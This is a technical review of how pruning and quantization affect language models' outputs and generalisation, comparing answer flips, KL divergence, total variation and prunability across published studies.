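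The random choice of heads may explain some of the jaggedness. Because of the retraining, even smooth curves would have measured recovery rather than the dense model's robustness. An experiment closer to the quantization test would remove individual weights without retraining, average over many masks at each checkpoint, and record the sparsity at which the loss exceeds a fixed tolerance.

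## When changed logits change a language model's answers

The relation between KL divergence and a model's answers depends on the text, the task and whether the model writes its answer or picks one from a list. An engineer who knows only that the divergence is 0.1 nats per token therefore has to measure how many answers change and whether the new ones are worse.

### Accuracy can hold while answers change

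In 2024, Dutta and colleagues found, mostly from quantization experiments, that a model's answers can flip while its accuracy stays about the same. They also tested Wanda and two other ways of removing weights. When they removed the last layers of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, MMLU accuracy changed little, but answer flips rose almost linearly with the number of layers removed. SliceGPT, which deletes rows and columns of the weight matrices, caused a significant number of flips even at very low sparsity.

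These pruning results appear only as charts. TechTalks' *Why accuracy is a misleading metric when evaluating compressed LLMs* (2024), a news article about the research, reports flip rates reaching 25 percent or more for layer removal and pruning, compared with up to 15 percent for quantization on some tasks. Flips rose with the amount removed, so the highest rates presumably came from the heaviest pruning.

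Accuracy holds up surprisingly well, given that a model that gets most questions right has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. On a four-option question, only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. Dutta and colleagues attribute this stability to models being less confident when they are wrong, so the same disturbance changes wrong answers more often than right ones. On MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's chosen option led the runner-up by an average of 0.76 in probability when the model was right, but only 0.43 when it was wrong.

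Storing that model's weights in four bits changed 5.0 percent of its right answers and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones. The model originally got 63.2 percent of the questions right, so out of every 100 questions it lost about 3.2 right answers and changed about 4.9 wrong ones. Roughly half of those changed wrong answers became correct, more than the one in three expected by chance, because the correct option is often the runner-up. Accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, although 5.7 percent of the answers switched between right and wrong.

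Random noise also flips answers without changing accuracy much. Dutta and colleagues added a little noise to every weight of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 49.4 to 49.0 percent, but 8.2 percent of its answers flipped. A similar flip rate after pruning is therefore weak evidence that the removed weights had any particular role in those answers.

Flips seem to carry information about quality that accuracy does not. The researchers compared quantized models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 graded. Among the larger models, those with more flips on MMLU tended to lose more points on MT-Bench, with a rank correlation of −0.75. The correlation between MMLU accuracy and MT-Bench score was only 0.36. Some smaller models scored slightly higher after compression, which the researchers attribute to inaccurate grading.

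Dutta and colleagues make a similar case against perplexity, because a fall in one token's probability can offset a rise in another's. They illustrated this by adding random noise to the log-probabilities of a Llama 2 model. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 even when the KL divergence reached 1.86 nats and the share of tokens the model predicted correctly fell from 61.3 to 42.5 percent.

This illustration overstates the problem. If the noise averages zero and doesn't depend on which token is correct, it raises the expected loss by exactly the KL divergence once softmax rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Perplexity should then have risen to about 37. It presumably stayed flat because the calculation left out the rescaling. Changes that cancel out can leave perplexity the same, but a large random disturbance would normally change it.

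### Why token flips grow as the square root of KL divergence

Ranking the quantized models by KL divergence on MMLU gives almost the same order as ranking them by answer flips, with a rank correlation of 0.981. But a ranking doesn't show how many flips to expect at a given divergence. Felicio measured this for individual tokens, using the 802 altered copies of 19 models mentioned earlier. The models had 1 to 72 billion parameters, and the alterations included several kinds of quantization, four kinds of pruning and random noise. The measurements covered 54 combinations of model and text, and the texts included mathematics solutions, exam answers and encyclopaedia articles.

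The four-token example shows why flips and KL divergence grow at different rates. The dense model's logits for *blue* and *grey* are 2.0 and 1.5, a margin of 0.5. Pruning shifts this margin by 0.7 in favor of *grey*, which becomes the top token. If every logit shift were half as large, the margin would change by only 0.35, and *blue* would remain the top token. The KL divergence would fall from 0.054 to 0.013 nats, about a quarter as much.

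Now consider a long text in which 10 percent of positions have margins between 0 and 1, spread evenly over that range. Suppose pruning changes every margin by 0.7, half the time in favour of the runner-up. It then flips half of the positions with margins below 0.7, or 3.5 percent of all positions. If the change in margin is 0.35, it flips 1.75 percent. Halving the shift halves the flips but quarters the KL divergence, so flips grow as the square root of KL divergence. In symbols,

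flip rate ≈ ½ · ρ · E|Δg|

where ρ is the share of positions per nat of margin, measured near a margin of zero, and Δg is the change in the margin. The ½ assumes that pruning helps the runner-up as often as it hurts it. Felicio checked this on 372 copies, and the median share of shifts in the runner-up's favour was 50.4 percent.

The measurements fit this prediction well. A square root is a power of 0.5, and the average fitted power ranged from 0.48 on encyclopaedia text to 0.53 on GSM8K. The relation held up to about 0.25 nats. Above 1 nat, there were about 21 percent more flips than predicted.

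The type of alteration made little difference to the flip rate at a given KL divergence. For one model on one text, copies made by pruning, rounding or adding noise fell on nearly the same curve. On average, no type's flip rate differed from that curve by more than 5.5 percent. Only layer removal clearly departed from this pattern, causing about 5.5 percent fewer flips than other methods at the same KL divergence. Zeroing individual weights therefore seems to change about as many top tokens as any other alteration that moves the output distribution equally far.

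### Why token flips track total variation

Total variation gives the flip rate more directly. Across the 802 copies, the flip rate divided by total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95 percent of copies. If pruning produces an average total variation of 0.10, the top token will probably change at about 10.5 percent of positions.

This isn't obvious from the definitions. At any one position, a flip is either 0 or 1, while total variation is usually a small fraction. The two agree only on average. To see why, suppose only two tokens compete at each position. If the margin is g, the leading token has a probability of σ(g) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). A small change Δg in the margin moves about σ(g)(1 − σ(g))|Δg| of probability from one token to the other. This is 0.25|Δg| when the tokens are tied and about 0.045|Δg| when the margin is 3. If the margins are evenly spread, adding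 up the contributions gives

TV ≈ ρ · E|Δg| · ∫₀^∞ σ(g)(1 − σ(g)) dg = ½ · ρ · E|Δg|

which is the same as the flip rate. Positions that flip contribute less than 1 each to total variation, and positions that move without flipping make up the difference.

Real text differs from this picture in two ways. Large margins are rarer than small ones, so fewer unflipped positions contribute to total variation, which raises the ratio. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers the ratio. Both effects are stronger when the model spreads probability over many tokens, so they largely cancel. The median ratio was 1.00 on GSM8K and 1.21 on natural encyclopaedia text.

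The ratio is not guaranteed to be near 1. Felicio proves that a token can flip only if total variation at that position is at least half the gap between the top two probabilities. In the four-token example, the gap is 0.219, so a flip requires a total variation of at least 0.110, and the actual value is 0.159. This bound allows far more flips than occur in practice, because a disturbance concentrated on near-ties could flip many tokens while moving very little probability.

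Pruned and quantized models disturb the logits much as random noise does, so they don't behave like that. When Felicio simulated random logit noise that produced the same KL divergence as each real copy, the simulation predicted the ratio with a median error of about 3 percent. The ratio is therefore a good rule for ordinary compression, but it could fail for a method that targets particular outputs.

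### Comparing KL divergence across texts

For one model on one text, KL divergence predicts the flip rate nearly as well as total variation does. After fitting one constant for each combination of model and text, Felicio could predict a new copy's flip rate with a median error of 2.4 percent from KL divergence and 1.6 percent from total variation. But the constant for KL divergence varied about fourfold across the 54 combinations, and by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 when only the text changed.

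Most of this variation in flips per unit of √KL comes from averaging over tokens, because divergence is concentrated in fewer tokens on GSM8K than on encyclopaedia text. Such differences in concentration account for 70 percent of the variation, measured on a logarithmic scale.

With typical constants from the study, a KL divergence of 0.10 nats on GSM8K corresponds to about 7 percent of tokens flipping, while 0.04 nats on natural encyclopaedia text corresponds to about 9 percent. Someone who compared only the KL divergences would wrongly conclude that the model measured on encyclopaedia text had fewer flipped tokens.

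Felicio took all pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10 percent and counted how often the copy with more flips had the lower divergence by each measure.

| Copies compared | Misordered by KL divergence | Misordered by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

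KL divergence still gives the right answer in about nine in ten of the hardest comparisons, so an old report that gives only KL divergence still has some value. Anyone with the per-token values can avoid most of the problem by taking the square root of each token's value before averaging.

### How well the relations hold for pruned models

Only about a quarter of the models in the sample were pruned. Of these 211 copies, 66 were made with magnitude pruning, 61 with Wanda, 60 with SparseGPT and 24 by removing layers. The rest of the sample was quantized or had noise added. The main results also exclude some copies with 50 to 70 percent of their weights removed, because their divergence was beyond the range of the study. The evidence is therefore weakest for layer removal and heavy pruning.

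In a test on computer code, Felicio wrote down predictions for eight of the models before generating the text. The prediction for total variation held easily, with median ratios between 0.98 and 1.05. The prediction that all types of alteration would stay close to one KL curve failed for every model. At a given KL divergence, SparseGPT caused a median of 21 percent more flips than expected, and Wanda 12 percent more. Removing half the weights had spread the divergence more evenly over the tokens than other methods did, so average KL divergence understated how far the pruned copies were from the dense model. Using KL divergence to compare a pruned model with a quantized one can therefore be misleading, even on a single text.

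Total variation did worse in a second test, on three models from outside the original study. On code, the median ratio fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, both below the registered minimum of 0.99. These errors are small in practice. For Mistral-Nemo, a total variation of 0.10 would mean that about 9 percent of tokens flip instead of 10 percent. When Felicio used results on one text to predict flips on another, the median errors for the three models were 10 to 16 percent with total variation and 34 to 53 percent with KL divergence.

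A more serious limit is that the number of changed tokens poorly predicts the harm they cause. The two pruned copies of Gemma 3 described earlier had nearly the same flip rate, yet accuracy fell 33.3 points with magnitude pruning and rose 4.8 points with Wanda. Perhaps magnitude pruning changed more of the digits and operations that determine the answer, while Wanda mostly changed wording. Felicio didn't test this explanation, but counting flips separately for numbers and ordinary words could help test it.

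### Multiple choice and generation

He et al. found a similar gap between types of task when they removed attention or MLP layers from Mistral models. The table gives average scores on three kinds of task. The retrieval tests used a version of Mistral trained to find relevant documents.

| Tasks | Full model | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (5 benchmarks) | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
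| Generation (5 benchmarks) | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| Retrieval (13 benchmarks) | 58.9 | 53.4 | 56.8 |

Removing attention layers slightly raised the multiple-choice average but cut the generation average by about 40 percent. Scores on the two programming benchmarks fell most, from 13.8 to 0.4 and from 4.9 to zero. Similarly, removing half the individual weights of a Qwen model lowered accuracy only mildly on the multiple-choice test HellaSwag but much more on GSM8K.

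The multiple-choice score of 69.8 measures only accuracy, so many individual answers could have changed even though the score was stable. Dutta and colleagues also found stable accuracy after removing layers, while the number of changed answers grew. Retrieval lost 5.5 points without the attention layers, so it is less robust than He and colleagues suggest when they describe it as largely comparable to the original.

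They propose that the gap arises mainly because softmax amplifies small changes in the logits and because errors build up as the model generates text.

### Does softmax amplify the damage?

The main evidence for the first cause is the cosine similarities that He and colleagues measured when they removed single layers, which stayed high for logits but not for probabilities. The hidden states were about as stable as the logits, except at the first and last layers. The researchers first considered whether the size of the vocabulary made the probabilities less stable, but concluded that it couldn't be the whole explanation, because the logits also have one entry per token and remained stable.

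Their formulas explain the contrast. For small shifts, the cosine similarity of the probabilities falls below 1 by about

Var_r(Δz) / (2T²), where r_i = p_i² / Σ_j p_j²

This formula gives nearly all the weight to the most probable tokens. Unlike the earlier formula for logits, it doesn't divide by the squared length of the whole logit vector.

Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens with logits typically about 5 in size, and pruning shifts each logit by a random amount of about 0.5. The cosine similarity of the logits is then about 0.995, but if the model spreads its probability over many tokens, the cosine similarity of the probabilities is only about 0.88. The change was already large enough to matter before softmax, because a shift of 0.5 can reorder tokens with similar logits. It looked tiny because cosine similarity measures change relative to the length of the whole vector of 100,000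 logits.

Softmax shrinks the change when we measure it by straight-line distance. At a temperature of 1, the probability vector can move at most half as far as the logit vector. In the four-token example, the logits move by 0.51 and the probabilities by 0.22. So the claim that softmax amplifies the change depends heavily on using cosine similarity to measure it.

Softmax also keeps the tokens in the same order as their logits. A model that always writes the most probable token would produce the same text if it used the logits directly, so softmax cannot explain why generation fails when tokens are chosen this way. Multiple-choice scoring usually involves softmax too, since it compares the probabilities of the options.

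Part of the first explanation still holds despite this objection. He and colleagues also found large KL divergences, which don't have cosine similarity's problems, and changes in token probabilities directly affect a model that samples its tokens. The log-probabilities of the answer options, however, followed a similar pattern before and after pruning, often with the same option on top, even when the most probable tokens changed a lot. This may explain the stable multiple-choice scores better than softmax does, because a multiple-choice test compares only a few tokens, and pruning may happen to preserve their order while disturbing the rest.

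### Do errors build up during generation?

A language model makes one decision to answer a multiple-choice question but hundreds to write out a solution. During generation, pruning introduces error at each new token in two ways. The pruned weights process the current token differently, and the attention layers read stored results from earlier positions, which pruning has already altered. When the pruned and original models then choose different tokens, their outputs diverge further.

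He and colleagues tested this on the Qwen model with eight attention layers removed. Its outputs were much closer to the dense model's at the first generated token than at later ones. This fits the explanation, but the comparison exaggerates the damage. If one model begins a correct solution with "Natalia sold" and the other with "In April", their predictions for the third word will differ greatly though neither has made a mistake.

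The lower generation scores could also arise without early errors making later ones more likely, because longer answers give a model more chances to fail. With eight attention layers removed, Mistral kept about 75 percent of its original GSM8K score. If each token in a 100-token solution had an independent 0.3 percent chance of a fatal mistake, about 74 percent of solutions would have none.

Results for a quantized model suggest that compression changes long answers more often because the model makes more decisions in writing them. Dutta and colleagues stored the weights of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in eight bits. Only 1.7 percent of its answers flipped on MMLU and 2.1 percent on TriviaQA, where it writes short answers to trivia questions. On GSM8K, where it writes out its reasoning, 14.3 percent flipped. TriviaQA is also an easier test for this model, so length may not be the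 only reason. GSM8K accuracy fell only from 54.6 to 54.3 percent, because the changes helped almost as often as they hurt.

Heavier damage can make an answer break down after a few words. When He and colleagues removed four attention layers from the Qwen model, it still solved a simple word problem about selling hair clips. With eight removed, it wrote a few sensible words and then a long string of random digits. Such a quick breakdown probably reflects severe damage to each prediction, made worse by the nonsense already in the context, rather than a slow accumulation of small errors.

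Lighter pruning can also leave long generation intact. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) studies pruned models that reason at length. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, a judge gave the unpruned model a score of 2.50 and a model with 20 percent of its weights removed by Wanda a score of 2.63. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the scores were 2.23 and 2.30. These differences could easily be noise in the judging, but there is no sign of a collapse.

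An experiment could separate the two effects by giving the pruned model the first part of the dense model's solution and letting it finish. If early errors cause most of the failures, accuracy should recover sharply with a correct beginning, more than we would expect just from having fewer tokens left to generate.

### Choosing a statistic

The best statistic depends on what the pruned model is for. Some systems need exact agreement with the dense model. In speculative decoding, for example, a faster draft model proposes tokens and the full model keeps those that match its own choices. Felicio tested this with two Qwen models, using quantized or smaller models as drafts. Total variation predicted the share of accepted tokens with an average error of 1.1 to 2.4 percent, compared with 2.5 to 22.3 percent for KL divergence. But if both models are available, counting flips takes no more computation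 than either measure, so total variation is most useful for interpreting published results.

Judging a model's quality requires testing it on the task itself. If users will ask the model to write solutions, the test should have it write them, because teacher forcing and multiple-choice accuracy don't measure how the model's own earlier tokens affect its later ones.

| Question | Suitable statistic |
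|---|---|
| Will the pruned model choose the same tokens? | Token flip rate on the intended task |
| Which of two pruned copies is closer to the same dense model on one text? | Total variation, or KL divergence if the pruning methods are similar |
| How do results on different texts or models compare? | Total variation, reported separately for each text |
| How many answers will users see change? | Answer flips, plus changes from one wrong answer to another |
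| Does the pruned model predict text less well? | Test loss or perplexity |
| Is it worse at a task? | Accuracy on that task, using generated answers where the task requires them |

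## Whether tolerance to pruning predicts generalisation

Engineers usually measure how pruning changes a model's outputs to judge the pruned copy, but Kuhn and colleagues used pruning to learn about the dense network. They found that image classifiers that could lose more of their weights without a rise in training loss usually had smaller generalisation gaps. If this held widely, engineers could estimate how well a network will do on new data using only its training data. The evidence is weaker than the headline correlation suggests, mainly because many of the networks in the main test used different amounts of dropout, which trains a network to work with parts missing.

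### Prunability

The idea comes from Occam's razor, the principle that simpler models generalise better. The number of weights is a poor measure of simplicity because wider networks have more weights but often generalise better. Kuhn and colleagues therefore use prunability, the smallest fraction k of a network's weights that satisfies

L(network with fraction k kept) ≤ (1 + β) · L(dense network)

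where L is the cross-entropy loss on the training data and β is the tolerance, set to 0.1. The procedure is:

1. Measure the dense network's training loss.
2. Set the 98 percent of weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, without retraining.
3. Measure the training loss again.
4. If it is more than 10 percent above the original, return to the dense weights, remove a slightly smaller fraction and repeat step 3.
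5. Otherwise, stop and record the fraction of weights left.

Suppose the dense network's training loss is 0.200, so the limit is 0.220. If the loss is 0.219 with 68 percent of the weights removed and 0.230 with 70 percent removed, the prunability is 0.32, the fraction of weights remaining at 68 percent. A lower value means a more robust network. Kuhn and colleagues also tested a version that removes random weights, and they report that the exact tolerance made little difference to the predictions.

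Measuring prunability as a fraction of the weights instead of a count changes what it predicts. As residual networks were made wider, their test error and the fraction of weights left after pruning both fell, but the number of weights left rose. The count would therefore wrongly predict that wider networks generalise worse. However, some of the fall in the fraction could be automatic, because wider networks have more weights in total. A network that needs 1 million of its 10 million weights has a prunability of 0.10. Adding 10 million useless weights would lower this to 0.05 without changing what the network computes.

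### The PAC-Bayes argument

The theoretical motivation is a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the average generalisation gap of randomly altered copies of a network. The limit depends on the KL divergence between two distributions over weights, one chosen before training (the prior) and one that depends on the trained weights (the posterior). The argument has four steps:

1. For the prior, draw every weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then set each to zero with probability s.
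2. For the posterior, take the trained weights w, add noise from the same normal distribution, and apply a random mask of the same kind.
3. Compare the two. The masks have the same distribution in both, so only surviving weights contribute. Each adds w_i²/2 and survives with probability 1 − s, which gives a KL divergence of (1 − s)‖w‖²/2.
4. Insert this into the general bound, and add log c to account for trying c different values of s.

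With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples,

average gap ≤ √( [ (1 − s)‖w‖²/2 + log(m/δ) + log c ] / (2(m − 1)) )

Removing more weights lowers the limit. With 50,000 training examples, δ = 0.05, 50 values of s and a squared weight norm of 10,000, the limit falls from 22.4 percentage points at s = 0 to 7.2 at s = 0.9.

The paper uses α in its bound for the fraction of weights removed, but in its definition of prunability for the fraction kept. A reader who gives α the same meaning in both would conclude that less robust networks should generalise better, which is the opposite of the paper's claim.

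The bound is also vacuous for many large networks, as Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge. With a squared norm of 1 million and half the weights removed, it limits the gap to 158 percentage points, but the gap can't exceed 100 anyway. The bound also assumes that weights are removed at random and that noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added, which would overwhelm a weight of 0.1. In the experiments, the main version of prunability removes the smallest weights and adds no noise. The bound is therefore a reason to look for a correlation, but finding one doesn't confirm the theory.

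Some compression-based bounds are tighter, but they may not explain generalisation either. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined a leading bound of this kind and found that compression itself caused many training errors, and that these errors accounted for most of the bound's value. The term meant to capture complexity barely changed as training data increased.

### The test on 324 image classifiers

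Kuhn and colleagues trained 324 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used every combination of three widths, three depths, three dropout rates (0, 0.2 and 0.5), three strengths of weight decay, and training with or without data augmentation (random crops, flips and shifts). They trained each combination from two random starts.

They compared each measure with the generalisation gap using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs that the measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the measure orders pairs no better than guessing.

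| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Prunability, smallest weights first | 0.65 | 82% |
| Prunability, random weights | 0.58 | 79% |
| Tolerance of random noise in the weights | 0.43 | 71% |
| Training loss summed over all epochs | 0.71 | 85% |
| Normalised margins | 0.81 | 90% |

Prunability predicted generalisation clearly better than tolerance of noise did. The summed training loss, which reflects how quickly a network learned, did slightly better than prunability and takes almost no extra work to compute. Normalised margins, which measure how far training examples lie from the boundary between classes, had an advantage because a regression fitted their many statistics to the generalisation gaps of trained networks. The best single margin statistic scored 0.63, about the same as prunability.

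Because the tolerance is relative, a network that fits its training data very closely could look fragile. A training loss of 0.1 can rise by 0.01 nats before it reaches the limit, but a loss of 0.001 can rise by only 0.0001. This effect probably doesn't explain the result, because the final training loss had a rank correlation of only 0.02 with the generalisation gap.

### How much of the result comes from dropout?

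A correlation across all 324 networks can be due mostly to one training setting. To check for this, Kuhn and colleagues also calculated the correlation among networks that differed in only one setting. The average in the last row below excludes dropout.

| Setting that varies | Prunability | Tolerance of noise | Normalised margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout rate | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Depth | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
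| Width | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Data augmentation | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Weight decay | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Average without dropout | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Prunability predicts the generalisation gap well when dropout varies, modestly when depth or width varies, and not at all when weight decay or data augmentation varies. Without dropout, it predicts the gap no better on average than tolerance of noise does.

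Gomez, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Sparse Networks Using Targeted Dropout* that dropout "itself enforces sparsity tolerance during training". Dropout is also a standard way to reduce overfitting. Networks trained with more dropout could therefore have both a lower prunability and a smaller generalisation gap, even if neither caused the other.

Differences in dropout rate could account for most of the overall correlation of 0.65. About 67 percent of all pairs among the 324 networks differ in dropout rate. If prunability orders those pairs as well as it orders networks that differ only in dropout, they contribute 0.47 of the 0.65. The remaining pairs would then need a correlation of 0.55 among themselves, which seems high given the other rows of the table, so the true contribution of dropout is probably larger than 0.47. This is an inference from the published table,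 and computing the correlation within each dropout rate would show whether it is right.

There are two reasons not to dismiss the result altogether. First, networks that differ in only one setting may have very similar gaps, so random variation between training runs can hide a real relation. None of the measures in the table exceeded 0.11 for data augmentation or 0.08 for weight decay. Second, dropout might also work by making networks simpler, in which case prunability would be measuring the right property.

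However, training can change tolerance to pruning without changing generalisation much. Gomez and colleagues trained two small networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with targeted dropout, which mostly drops the smallest weights. Before pruning, their accuracies differed by only two points. Removing the 75 percent of weights with the smallest magnitudes lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 38.1 to 26.1 percent, while the other network's accuracy stayed at about 40 percent. This difference in tolerance to pruning mostly reflects how the networks were trained.

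Dropout also distorts other measures. In theory, networks with a larger Frobenius norm, a measure of overall weight size, should generalise worse. In this test, however, the norm's correlation with the gap was −0.61, largely because it was −0.80 when dropout varied. A straight line fitted to the norm still explained 78 percent of the variation in the gap, compared with 54 percent for prunability. A measure can therefore predict generalisation well in one set of networks even when the theory behind it predicts the opposite relation.

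Zhang and Louis recommend testing any such measure against small changes in training. They changed the optimiser and learning rate of a residual network, which barely affected its test error but shifted a measure called the path norm by several orders of magnitude. Kuhn and colleagues used the same optimiser and initial learning rate for all 324 networks, so their grid doesn't test prunability in this way. The rescaling problem is some reason for concern because all their networks used batch normalisation, which makes a layer's output insensitive to the overall size of its weights. But random pruning, which avoids the problem, still reached 0.58, so rescaling is unlikely to have produced the main result.

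Other attempts to predict generalisation from a single number have also had limited success. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) discusses an earlier comparison of more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks, in which two measures that combined sharpness (sensitivity to small weight changes) with the size of the weights had limited explanatory power.

### Double descent

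As a network gets wider, its test loss sometimes falls, rises and then falls again. This pattern, called double descent, is a hard test for measures that only rise or only fall with size. Kuhn and colleagues trained convolutional networks of 32 widths on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. They varied only the width and the random seed, so differences in dropout can't explain these results.

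| Measure | Rank correlation with test loss | Rank correlation with test error |
|---|---|---|
| Prunability | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Tolerance of noise | 0.14 | −0.22 |
| Effective dimensionality | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Margins | 0.13 | 0.43 |

Other researchers had proposed effective dimensionality, which counts the directions in which the loss curves sharply, partly to explain double descent. Prunability tracked test loss better than any other measure tested, and it also showed double descent. However, its correlation with test loss was 0.36, which means it put only about 68 percent of pairs of networks in the right order, and its correlation with test error was much weaker.

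Loss and error can differ because loss depends on confidence. If a classifier makes fewer mistakes but becomes much more confident in the ones it still makes, its error falls while its loss rises. Prunability also uses cross-entropy loss, so it may partly track changes in confidence. In a second test, on an 18-layer residual network, prunability correlated strongly with test loss and test error, though less strongly than margins did.

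Kuhn and colleagues think prunability predicts generalisation better than tolerance of noise does because pruning acts more like simplification. In the residual network, removing weights sometimes lowered the test loss, while random changes of the same size to the same weights did not. In the convolutional network, pruning never lowered the test loss, but moderate pruning raised it less than noise did. In both networks, pruning generally raised the training loss more than noise did.

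### When more disruption goes with better accuracy

An earlier study seems to point the other way. Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019), in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, pruned image classifiers several times during training and let the remaining weights keep learning. They measured the instability of each pruning step as

instability = (test accuracy just before − test accuracy just after) / test accuracy just before

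If pruning reduces accuracy from 80 to 60 percent, the instability is 0.25. Stability is 1 minus this value.

They removed 42 percent of the weights in a VGG11 network and 46 percent in an 18-layer residual network, both trained on CIFAR-10. They removed the smallest filters (groups of weights that each detect one pattern) in some runs, random filters in others, and the largest filters in the rest. Less stable pruning went with higher final test accuracy, with a correlation between stability and accuracy of −0.73 for VGG11 and −0.43 for the residual network. Removing many of VGG11's largest filters at once sharply reduced accuracy, but accuracy recovered within a few epochs and ended up higher than with gentler pruning.

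When Bartoldson and colleagues removed 59 percent of the residual network's weights instead of 46 percent, removing the largest filters no longer gave better results than removing the smallest. They also found that accuracy stopped improving once pruning became very disruptive.

The benefit didn't require a smaller network. When the researchers set filters to zero for only 50 training batches and then let them learn again, final accuracy was about the same as with permanent removal. Adding random noise to the weights for long enough also improved accuracy. They conclude that pruning during training works much like noise, because the rest of the network has to learn features that still work when some of the inputs are damaged. *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (2022) supports this view. It kept the other effects of pruning without removing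 weights, and found that regularisation was important for good generalisation when some training labels were wrong.

The two groups used pruning to measure different things:

| | Kuhn and colleagues | Bartoldson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When they prune | Once, after training | Several times, during training |
| Training after pruning | None | Continues |
| What they measure | Training loss of the finished network with weights missing | Immediate drop in the unfinished network's test accuracy |
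| What they compare | Networks trained with different settings | Ways of pruning the same architecture |
| Main result | More tolerance goes with a smaller gap | Larger drops go with better final accuracy |

Both results can hold because a network that is damaged during training can become more tolerant of damage by the end. Bartoldson and colleagues found some evidence for this. Less stable pruning produced final networks that generalised better and whose loss was less sensitive to weight changes. Dropout similarly disrupts a network throughout training and leaves it more tolerant of missing parts. Measuring the prunability of networks trained with stable and unstable pruning would test this explanation directly.

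### Easy and hard image tasks

Tolerance to pruning also depends on the task, so comparing networks trained on different data is risky. The networks that Jankowski and colleagues trained to tell 7 from 9 were less robust than those trained to tell 0 from 7. Test accuracy before any damage was above 98 percent for every pair of digits, so the difference would not have shown up in an ordinary accuracy test.

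The gap between the tasks widened in a harsher test, in which Jankowski and colleagues replaced every weight with +1 or −1, according to its sign. Networks that told 0 from 3 kept nearly all their accuracy, while those that told 1 from 7 fell to about 50 percent, which is chance. A simple difference in weight size doesn't explain the effect of difficulty. On handwritten digits, the weights were less spread out for the easy task than for the hard one, but on pictures of clothing they were more spread out for the easy task.

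*Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2025) reports a much smaller effect of difficulty. Kumar trained networks with one hidden layer of 2 to 64 neurons to tell apart five pairs of digits. Four neurons were enough for 0 and 1, while 4 and 9 needed 12 to 24. Kumar then removed the smallest weights without retraining. Most networks for 0 and 1 showed no noticeable change even after losing 99 percent of their weights, and performance on 4 and 9 dropped only slightly. Serious damage was rare and mainly affected networks with barely enough neurons for their task.

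Both studies suggest that harder tasks need more of the network, but they disagree about how much this matters. They used different digit pairs and training methods. Kumar repeated each experiment with only three random seeds, while the other study's pruning tests used 100 random starts. Kumar cautions that the results may not extend beyond simple networks and handwritten digits.

A high prunability value could therefore mean that a network has overfitted, or that it has learned a difficult task well. The CIFAR-10 test avoids this ambiguity because every network has the same task. The ambiguity would remain when comparing a digit classifier with a medical image classifier, because their tasks differ.

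### Language models

No one appears to have published a test of whether prunability predicts generalisation across a set of language models. Such a test would be difficult because it needs many models trained with different settings. Large language models also tend to be trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so their average loss is often nearly the same on training text and similar new text. That leaves little generalisation gap to predict, although loss can still be lower on individual memorised examples.

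The closest evidence compares models trained for different lengths of time, and much of it conflicts with the idea that more robust models are better. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that when random noise of a fixed size was added to models' weights, those trained on more text started out better but lost more performance. With enough training, the extra loss outweighed the initial advantage, so a model trained for longer could end up worse. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports a similar pattern for quantization and proposes using the damage it causes as a sign of how fully trained a model is. In the Pythia experiments of Urdshals and colleagues, checkpoints also generally became harder to quantize as training went on and the local learning coefficient rose.

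Results for older models differ. *Train Large, Then Compress* (2020) found that longer pre-training barely changed how much accuracy the language model RoBERTa lost when its weights were stored in four bits, while larger models lost less than smaller ones. Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues found in *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models* (2023) that BERT, another early language model, could do without more of its weights when its pre-training data was larger. They trained the remaining weights on each task after pruning, so their result partly measures recovery. The newer studies also used much more training text, and a model may have spare capacity early in training that it later uses up. None of these studies compared training lengths by pruning without retraining, so they can't settle the question.

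Studies of task difficulty are more similar to the image experiments. Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, removed the smallest weights from Vicuna, a chat model, and tested it without retraining. They made multiple-choice questions harder by adding more answer options or giving fewer worked examples in the prompt. With five examples, removing up to 14 percent of the weights did not lower Vicuna's accuracy, but with no examples, removing that many did. Pruning with Wanda and SparseGPT also did more damage on harder tasks.

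Part of this pattern may come from how Yin and colleagues calculate damage. They divide the drop in accuracy by the dense model's accuracy, so the same drop looks larger on a harder task. Vicuna scored 78.4 percent on PIQA and 36.4 percent on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. A four-point drop would count as 5 percent damage on PIQA and 11 percent on OpenBookQA. Factors besides difficulty also matter. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that performance declined more slowly under pruning on reasoning tasks than on plain language modelling.

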